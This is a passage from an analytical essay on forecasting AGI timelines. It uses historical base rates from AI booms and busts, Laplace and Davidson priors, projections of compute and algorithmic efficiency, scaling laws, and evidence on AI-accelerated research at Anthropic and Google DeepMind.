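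ALPAC put the cost of machine translation research at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, since the total included computer equipment and the committee's own expenses. US government funding then mostly stopped for about twenty years. According to Hutchins's *Machine Translation*, research revived in the 1980s with new approaches. Later systems learned from huge collections of translated text, and anyone with a phone can now use one for free. A forecaster would have counted machine translation as a failure in 1970, even though by 2026 it had become a success that came decades late.

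In the second case, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill in 1972 for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), based on two months of reading and correspondence, described widespread disappointment with the field. Lighthill attributed this mainly to the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a better computer hardly helps. Programs succeeded only where their designers had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow task, such as working out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements.

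Some respected scientists had written to Lighthill predicting all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He suggested comparing such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out. Analysts use much the same base-rate argument today. British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. But Lighthill himself thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and by the 1990s machines were reading handwritten addresses and cheques.

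Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, describes the hope that such a machine would work out what its user wanted and then do it. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models that the project built, one of them with 512 processors working in parallel, and calls the system the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. But by 1992 the computer industry had gone in another direction, and the government offered the software free to anyone. A forecaster who had extrapolated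 the speed of these machines might have predicted it correctly and still misjudged how the project would turn out.

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. Its first goals were a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. The vehicle and the pilot's assistant did not succeed as integrated systems, and researchers went back to working on vision, speech and planning separately.

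Meanwhile, companies were selling expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. According to *AI memories*, a recollection of the business, the vendors as a whole didn't accomplish much, but American Express used the technology to support credit decisions, and airlines used it for scheduling and maintenance. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that many of these programs ran on, collapsed in 1987.

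These may not be four separate cases. The New York Times story that Watkins reproduces reports that the Pentagon began its programme partly to meet the Japanese challenge, so the last two booms had a common cause. Historians also disagree about how many busts there were. Wikipedia's *AI winter* counts two major winters, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and lists nine separate setbacks. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* argues that the first winter never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s, which would leave only one major bust.

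### Other technologies and a first count

Four cases are too few for a frequency, so forecasters usually add other technologies that disappointed their backers.

| Technology | Promise | Money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades | The estimate for ITER, the largest experiment, rose from about €5 billion in 2006 to over €20 billion | No plant sells electricity. In 2022 a US experiment released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel. ITER's managers plan to begin research operations in 2034 |
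| Driverless cars | In 2016 Ford promised driverless cars for ride-hailing by 2021 | General Motors alone put over $10 billion into its Cruise taxis before it stopped in 2024 | Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but most cars still need one |
| Airborne Laser | In 1996 the US Air Force ordered a laser, carried by a Boeing 747, to destroy missiles soon after launch | About $5 billion | It destroyed a test missile in 2010, but its range was too short for combat and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011 |
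| Nuclear-powered bomber | From 1946 the US Air Force wanted an aircraft that could fly for days without refuelling | About $1 billion | President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power |

Together with the four AI booms, that makes eight cases. None delivered what its promoters had promised by the promised date or before the money ran out. By 2026, however, machine translation works, and computers can work out what a user wants, though not by the Fifth Generation's methods. A generous scorer would also count driverless cars, DARPA's self-driving vehicle and perhaps the all-purpose intelligence that Lighthill's correspondents expected. The count is therefore 0 out of 8 for delivery on time and 2 to 5 out of 8 for delivery by 2026.

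The definition of each case also affects its score. The Airborne Laser failed, but armed forces now have smaller lasers that can shoot down drones, so a forecaster who wrote "laser weapons" in the first column instead would record a late success.

### The chance of something that has never happened

A count of 0 out of 8 doesn't mean the chance is zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His answer is called the rule of succession.

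Suppose that each attempt, or trial, has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and that before the first trial every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all those values:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

By the same reasoning, the chance of $n+m$ failures in a row is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that $m$ more failures will follow the $n$ that have already happened:

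$$P(m \text{ more failures}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. This is the ordinary frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For 0 successes in 8 trials, it gives 1 in 10. The estimate for AI depends on how many past booms are counted as ending in an AI winter. If every past boom ended in a bust, the chance that the next one will is 67% after one boom, 75% after two and 91% after nine.

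To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a failed trial. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is

$$1 - \frac{71}{81} \approx 12\%$$

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains the problem with this number. If every value of $p$ is equally likely at the start, then the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are implausibly high for an ambitious research project, and starting with them makes the estimate after 70 failures too high as well.

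Davidson's solution is to choose the first year's chance deliberately. Call it $1/N$. Instead of one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the forecaster begins with one imaginary success and $N-1$ imaginary failures, which makes small values of $p$ more likely than large ones. The formula becomes

$$P(m \text{ more failures}) = \frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

Setting $N=2$ gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice for AGI is $N=300$, and the chance for the next ten years falls to

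$$1 - \frac{369}{379} \approx 2.6\%$$

The 70 years of failure have little effect on this second figure, lowering the chance for a single year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who expected the work to take centuries should barely change their estimate because of those years, though people often cite them as if they settled the matter. Davidson also concludes that a very low estimate has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone started, that AGI would be extremely hard.

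Davidson arrived at the 1 in 300 by deriving a first-year chance from each of four reference classes. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | First year's chance | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that a serious scientific field is trying to reach, cautious reading | 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| The same class, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 7.8% |
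| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 4.8% |
| Ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 5.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 4.0% |

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least informative because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He finds scientific goals the most relevant, and his evidence for them is a list of 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The class of transforming technologies contains only two events, or none if the impact must be as large as AGI's.

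A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work, argues that the method is useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way of spreading belief over how much work AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances in these models were within a factor of two of those in his own. This answers the objection about trials, but the choice of the first-year chance is still largely subjective.

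### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of progress because some years see far more research than others. In 1956, only a handful of people worked on AI, and they had very little computing power. Davidson therefore also counts trials by effort, treating each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial.

In a typical field, taking the average for US research from 1930 to 2014, effort grew by 4.3% a year, which makes about 4.2 trials a year. Davidson's preferred figure for AI, based on the number of published papers, was about 11%, or 10.5 trials a year. Each year of AI research then counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary years. The 70 years of failure become 174, the next ten years become 25, and with the same starting chance of 1 in 300 the result is

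$$\frac{25}{299 + 174 + 25} \approx 5.0\%$$

This is nearly twice the calendar figure. It isn't 2.5 times as high because the faster pace also adds failures to the past.

Compute raises the figure further, since it has grown much faster than the number of researchers. In one version, Davidson treats five doublings of the compute used for the largest training run as equal to one doubling of total research. He based this on image recognition, where better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years, while research effort roughly doubled. On that exchange rate, one doubling of compute is worth about 3.3 ordinary years. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run has doubled 70 times since 1956 and will double another 20 times in the next ten years, which means growing fourfold every year. The past is then worth 231 ordinary years and the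 next decade 66:

$$\frac{66}{299 + 231 + 66} \approx 11\%$$

A forecaster who treats each doubling of compute as a trial can therefore start from the same sceptical 1 in 300 and finish close to Laplace's 12%. The next decade would contain more than a quarter as many doublings as the previous seventy years, so past failures count for less. But counting doublings also requires a forecast of compute, which comes from extrapolating a trend, so the base-rate method is no longer separate from the trend method.

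A later starting date raises the estimate only modestly. One could argue that serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Counting from then raises the ten-year calendar figure from 2.6% to 3.0% if the first-year chance is 1 in 300, and from 5.6% to 7.4% if it is 1 in 100.

Davidson's 2021 estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. It gave equal initial weight to years, research effort and compute, and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. The calculation deliberately leaves out how close existing systems are to AGI. Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near it. But models now complete tasks that take a skilled person hours, so in 2026 the omission more likely makes the figures too low.

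### The choice of class decides the answer

In 1866 the logician John Venn pointed out that any individual belongs to many groups, or reference classes, and that each can give a different probability. An insurer might know the death rate for Englishmen and the death rate for people with tuberculosis, but have no figures for Englishmen with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice doesn't help with AGI, because the narrow classes contain no past cases and the wide ones include things as different as bombers and theorems.

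A forecaster can compare three reference classes that people use for AI. If AI is a hyped technology, the eight cases above suggest about a 10% chance of delivery on time. If it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, its arrival is hardly in doubt, and the main uncertainty is how many decades firms will take to reorganise around it. If it is a field with fast, documented growth, like computer chips, data storage and gene sequencing, the main uncertainty is how long that growth will last.

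Laplace's rule also applies to the last class if each year of continued growth is a trial and a break in the trend is the event that hasn't happened yet. A trend that has held for 15 years would have a 16 in 21 chance, or 76%, of holding for another five. So the formula that sceptics can use to doubt AGI also favours the continuation of an established trend. This estimate is no more reliable than the 12%, since it also assumes almost no prior knowledge, but it shows that taking the outside view doesn't by itself mean expecting less progress. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, classify Ray Kurzweil's forecast of exponential AI progress as an outside view because he puts AI in a class with other exponential trends in computing.

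The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo would rather drop the term “outside view.” Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists eight things that people call by that name, including trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He objects that the forecasting research supports reference classes, but people use its authority to support untested hunches. He wants them to name their method, and to call a comparison with one or two loosely similar cases an analogy.

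A reviewer of the post replies that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and that remembering to take an outside view often improves a forecast. Another reader sees a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Both points seem fair, but an analyst writing for others should still take Kokotajlo's advice. Readers have no way to check "on the outside view, AGI is unlikely," but if they are told "none of these eight projects delivered on time," they can examine the eight projects and dispute the comparison.

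The choice of these eight projects is open to dispute, because they are on the list for having disappointed people. The Moon landing isn't usually called hype, although President Kennedy's 1961 promise to reach the Moon within the decade was bolder than most of the promises above. The US Navy sent its first Polaris missile submarine on patrol in 1960, years ahead of the original plan. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule and finished in 13. Adding these three raises the count of successes from 0 out of 8 to 3 out of 11, and Laplace's estimate from 10% to 31%. That isn't the true base rate either, since the three successes are as hand-picked as the failures.

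The base rate can also be biased in the other direction. Davidson's 11 scientific achievements are all successes, so their median of 75 years leaves out every field that never reached its goal. He adjusts for this in his cautious estimate, but he relies on judgement because nobody has a full list of the failures.

### Hype cycles and failed predictions

Since 1995, the research firm Gartner has published charts that show new technologies rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing slowly towards ordinary use. If most technologies followed this curve, they could serve as a reference class for AI, and a forecaster could find AI's place on the curve and predict what comes next.

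Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's main charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved through the stages roughly as expected. Dozens appeared once and never again. In 2024 The Economist used Mullany's data to estimate that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the "trough of disillusionment" never come out. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert reviewed the academic research in 2016 and also found that patterns of hype were inconsistent from one technology to another.

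The six-in-ten figure is closer to a real base rate than anything in the essays on AGI, because Gartner put the technologies on its charts before anyone knew how they would turn out. The figure still depends on which technologies Gartner chose to include, mostly products that companies might buy. AI has also already come out of the trough at least once.

Another approach is to use the predictions themselves as a reference class. Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away against 95 dated predictions made since 1950, each reduced to a single year. Of the 62 that they classed as expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They found little support for a rival theory, that people predict AI for the end of their own lives,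 since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper became well known for claiming that experts did no better than amateurs, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the claim came from a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to mark experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes a later analysis in which Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation. The clustering mostly held up, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead, but the share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers.

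The database also over-represents people who liked making public predictions. It seems to count a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie as a single entry, although he surveyed about ten times as many people as made known public predictions in that period. Most of the computer scientists he surveyed apparently expected, correctly, that human-level AI would take until after 2014, while the prominent public predictions of the time were wrong.

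The 15 failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Until AGI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, so the record would look just as bad one year before AGI as a hundred years before it. The study does support wide uncertainty. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no feedback until then.

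In both surveys and public forecasts, the expected date has lately moved closer, rather than receding by a year every year as the joke also implies it should. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in compute-based models. They treat the agreement between methods as a stronger signal than any single method, but warn that the methods share serious weaknesses and that few of their forecasts can be checked yet.

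### Choosing a class before seeing its answer

A forecaster can find a reference class to support almost any answer, so they should choose the class before working out what it implies. These rules make that easier to do and easier for readers to check.

1. Write down the event first, and use only cases that bear on it. The history of electric motors, for example, helps with questions about adoption but not with questions about capability.
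2. Take the cases from a list that somebody made before the outcomes were known. An old Gartner chart, a magazine's technologies to watch from 2005 or the research lines in a past defence budget will all contain forgotten successes as well as famous failures.
3. Fix the scoring in advance, with separate columns for "on time", "late" and "not yet". Machine translation and fusion power are both failures in the first column, but only fusion is still one in the last.
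4. Merge cases with a common cause. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing are closer to one and a half cases than to two.
5. Use at least three classes, and set their weights before calculating anything. A forecaster might give half the weight to scientific goals on the cautious reading (2.6%), a fifth to the optimistic reading (7.8%) and the rest to the count by compute (11%). The result is about 6% for AGI within ten years. Publish the three separate figures as well, because the spread between them is more informative than the average.
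6. Call it an analogy if there are only a few cases. With fewer than about ten, adding or removing a single one can change the estimate more than any evidence about AI would.
7. Try the same method on other technologies. Davidson supposes that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expects fewer than one of them to arrive in a decade. If a method gives each of the ten a 30% chance, it predicts three such arrivals every ten years, and the first-year chance is too high.

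## How to project computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Counting past failures by doublings of compute already requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow. Trend forecasters start with that forecast too. They measure the growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency, multiply the two to get effective compute, and then estimate what AI could do with that much of it. Calculating effective compute takes only arithmetic on measured trends, though one of the measurements is poor. Estimating AI's abilities from effective compute takes much more judgement.

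### Training compute

Developers of leading models rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders work it out. If they know a model's size and the amount of text in its training, they can use a simple rule: about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needed

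$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Forecasters who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run. This estimate, like one based on the model's size, can easily be off by a factor of two. Forecasters then plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the largest models and fit a straight line.

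Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train models that ranked among the top five has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in all. Two other figures on the dashboard allow a rough check. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power of a dollar's worth of AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year.

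A trend line fitted to six years of data can hide a change in the last year. Epoch AI's essay on efficiency, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Forecasters should therefore look at the latest year separately and test whether chips, power and money allow compute growth to continue.

### Algorithmic efficiency

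Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute. The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Few models sit at any one level, so a single unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold ($5^{12}$) in a year.

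Other researchers fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date across many AI systems. This uses more of the data but needs more assumptions. One common assumption, that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one published growth rate as much as nine times too high.

For a while, the standard estimate was that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Ho and colleagues, including Epoch AI researchers, published it in 2024, using data on the initial training of language models. Other estimates were similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the three figures was a guess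 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

In 2025, Ho's group, Aaron Scher, and a team of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published new estimates, most of them higher. The table also includes the best guess from Epoch AI's essay, which is meant to cover the later stages of training too.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
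| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10× | 2× to 50× |

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to believe at first, because OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs despite coming out almost six years apart. At that rate, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Better training data probably explains a good part of the gain. Developers now filter their data heavily, pay for expert examples and use existing models to write more of them. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

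Another part of the explanation is that some inventions help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the curves to $10^{23}$ operations gives a total efficiency gain of over 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the transformer and a later change in the balance between model size and training data. That estimate extrapolates across five powers of ten, because their largest experiments used only about $10^{18}$ operations.

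If this is right, compute and efficiency don't grow independently. The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM rose about fourfold while compute rose thirtyfold. At that rate, a laboratory that increases its compute fivefold a year will measure a doubling of efficiency over the LSTM every year, even if nobody invents anything. If compute grew only 2.5 times a year, the yearly efficiency gain would drop to about 1.5 times. So a forecaster who expects a chip shortage should lower the growth rates of both compute and efficiency. This matters less if most of the recent gains came from better data, which the essay considers the better explanation for the latest year.

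### Effective compute

Suppose that compute grows 4.5 times a year, a little below Epoch AI's central estimate, and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5 times a year, and over four years it grows by

$$(4.5 \times 3)^4 \approx 33{,}000$$

This means a laboratory in late 2030 could train a model that would have required 33,000 times as much compute with late-2026 methods. Other plausible rates give very different totals.

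| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 10,000× |
| 4.5× | 3× | 33,000× |
| 5× | 3× | 51,000× |
| 5× | 10× | 6.3 million× |
| 5× | 50× | 3.9 billion× |

Most of the spread in projections comes from algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth, 4 to 6 times a year, leads to a fivefold difference between the low and high ends after four years. The range for efficiency growth, 2 to 50 times a year, leads to a difference of almost 400,000-fold.

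Algorithmic efficiency also determines how soon other people can copy a dangerous model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to match a given model falls 81-fold in four years. If it improves tenfold a year, the compute falls 10,000-fold. This calculation should include distillation, but a forecast of the most advanced models should give it little weight, because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from.

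### From effective compute to ability

A model with 33,000 times the effective compute is not 33,000 times as capable. The usual link between the two is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as developers train it with more compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, fell as a small power of compute:

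$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and 33,000 times lowers it by about 41%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law with a floor, because even a perfect model can't know for certain what a person will write next. With the best balance of model size and data, their law is roughly

$$L = 1.69 + k\,C^{-0.15}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a loss of about 1.94 on this formula. With 33,000 times the compute the loss falls to about 1.74, or by 10%. The two teams used different text, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much depends on the shape of the curve.

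A security analyst can't tell from either percentage which specific skills a model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, including recipes and football reports, so a model could learn to write working exploits while its loss hardly changed. Better data aimed at one skill can also improve that skill far more than the law suggests.

Forecasters can track capability more directly by using test results instead of loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its leading score rose by 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year throughout, each tenfold increase added about 5 points before reasoning models and 12 points after. The 33,000-fold increase would then add 23 points at the earlier rate or 54 at the later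 one. Another possibility is that reasoning models made algorithms suddenly more efficient, so effective compute grew faster while the points gained per tenfold increase stayed the same. Index scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but a forecast fitted to them in the summer of 2024 would have been far too low in either case.

The index also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score, 166, and led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. An analyst forecasting hacking ability should fit the trend to hacking tests, or at least to the length of software tasks that models can complete.

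### How the biological anchors forecast went wrong

The best-known forecast of when transformative AI will arrive based on compute is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. A brain performs perhaps $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person reaches adulthood in very roughly $10^9$ seconds, which gives $10^{24}$ operations. All the brains in the history of evolution give about $10^{41}$. Between these extremes were several estimates based on training a neural network about as large as a brain. Cotra weighted all the estimates, then projected when someone could afford the compute required. The median date was around 2050.

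That date was probably too late, although nobody can check it yet. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, partly because she suspected that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Halving every two and a half years makes methods 16 times as efficient after a decade, whereas threefold gains each year make them about 59,000 times as efficient. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this error alone may have made the median more than a decade too late.

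In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She had settled on a lower bar for it, centred on automating research, and had become more confident that training on short tasks would be enough. Both changes reduced the compute she thought AI would need. Her earlier estimate of how much compute that capability required had erred toward later dates, as had the efficiency estimate. By the time of Epoch AI's essay, her median was probably in the 2030s.

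The anchors don't work as thresholds on their own. Cotra therefore gave a wide range of probabilities instead of one threshold, but readers mostly remembered 2050. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 500 times the lifetime figure, and it wasn't transformative. A sceptic can reasonably say the comparison with brains added little.

### How wide to draw the error band

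Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far to trust an extended trend in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They studied the costs of technologies, which often fall exponentially, and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly change, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the technology continues from its new position and doesn't catch up with the old trend line.

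A forecaster who has seen $m$ yearly changes estimates the drift from their average and extends it for $\tau$ years. The future shocks add up, which contributes $\tau\sigma^2$ to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and that mistake repeats every year, which contributes $\tau^2\sigma^2/m$. In total:

$$\text{variance of error} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

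More data shrinks only the contribution from the estimated drift. Even with a perfect estimate of the drift, the shocks would still accumulate.

Farmer and Lafond tested the idea on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. From each past year, they made forecasts using only the few preceding years of data, then compared them with what happened. After they allowed for shocks correlated from one year to the next, the formula predicted the size of the forecast errors well across very different technologies. Because they left out technologies with no clear improvement, the test measures how well an established trend can be extrapolated, not how often a new technology develops one.

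Suppose, for illustration, that a typical shock changes a year's growth in effective compute by a factor of two, and that the forecaster has six years of data. The 80% band around a four-year forecast of 33,000 then runs from about 2,400 to 460,000, a factor of 14 either way. Twelve years of data would reduce that factor to 9. Extending the forecast to eight years, still with six years of data, would raise it to about 80.

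These wide bands are much narrower when expressed as dates. Effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year in this example, so a 14-fold error moves the date by only about a year. Poor measurement of efficiency adds more uncertainty. With compute growing fivefold a year, the 33,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 4.5 years if efficiency doubles annually and 1.9 years if it grows 50-fold annually.

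Most of the width in a forecast's range of dates should come from uncertainty about how much compute an ability needs. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors were 17 powers of ten apart, which is 15 years of growth at 13.5-fold a year. If an analyst thinks a hacking ability needs between 100 and 1 million times today's effective compute, the same growth rate puts it between 1.8 and 5.3 years away. Uncertainty about the growth rate would widen that range further.

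The technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied are also an imperfect reference class for compute. Farmer and Lafond measured costs, but most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, which a company can cut in a week. Sarma and colleagues think that compute trends and scaling laws have predictive value, but they want outsiders to challenge compute-based models as rigorously as they challenge climate models. A random-walk error band is calculated as if the trend's average growth rate were constant, and in 2026 the main debate about the trend became whether that rate would change.

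### Whether AI is steepening its own trend

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, projections based on past growth rates will be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has started. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

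The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, whose scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other factors mattered more in late 2025.

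Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone could show one jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with unreleased models.

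There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment, although Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a large acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own figures were also close to METR's. The company said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference matters mainly because a factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's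 July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

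*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. This needn't contradict the October finding, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more help from AI every year just to keep its old pace. Things may also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been exaggerating to promote the product.

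A doubling of the overall pace of progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Training compute is not growing any faster, so all the extra speed has to come from algorithmic efficiency. Working backwards from METR's figure, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that efficiency would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The estimate depends on the normal rate of efficiency improvement, which is disputed. With compute growing fivefold a year, efficiency must improve 2.7 times as fast if its normal rate is tenfold a year, but 3.5 times as fast if its normal rate is threefold.

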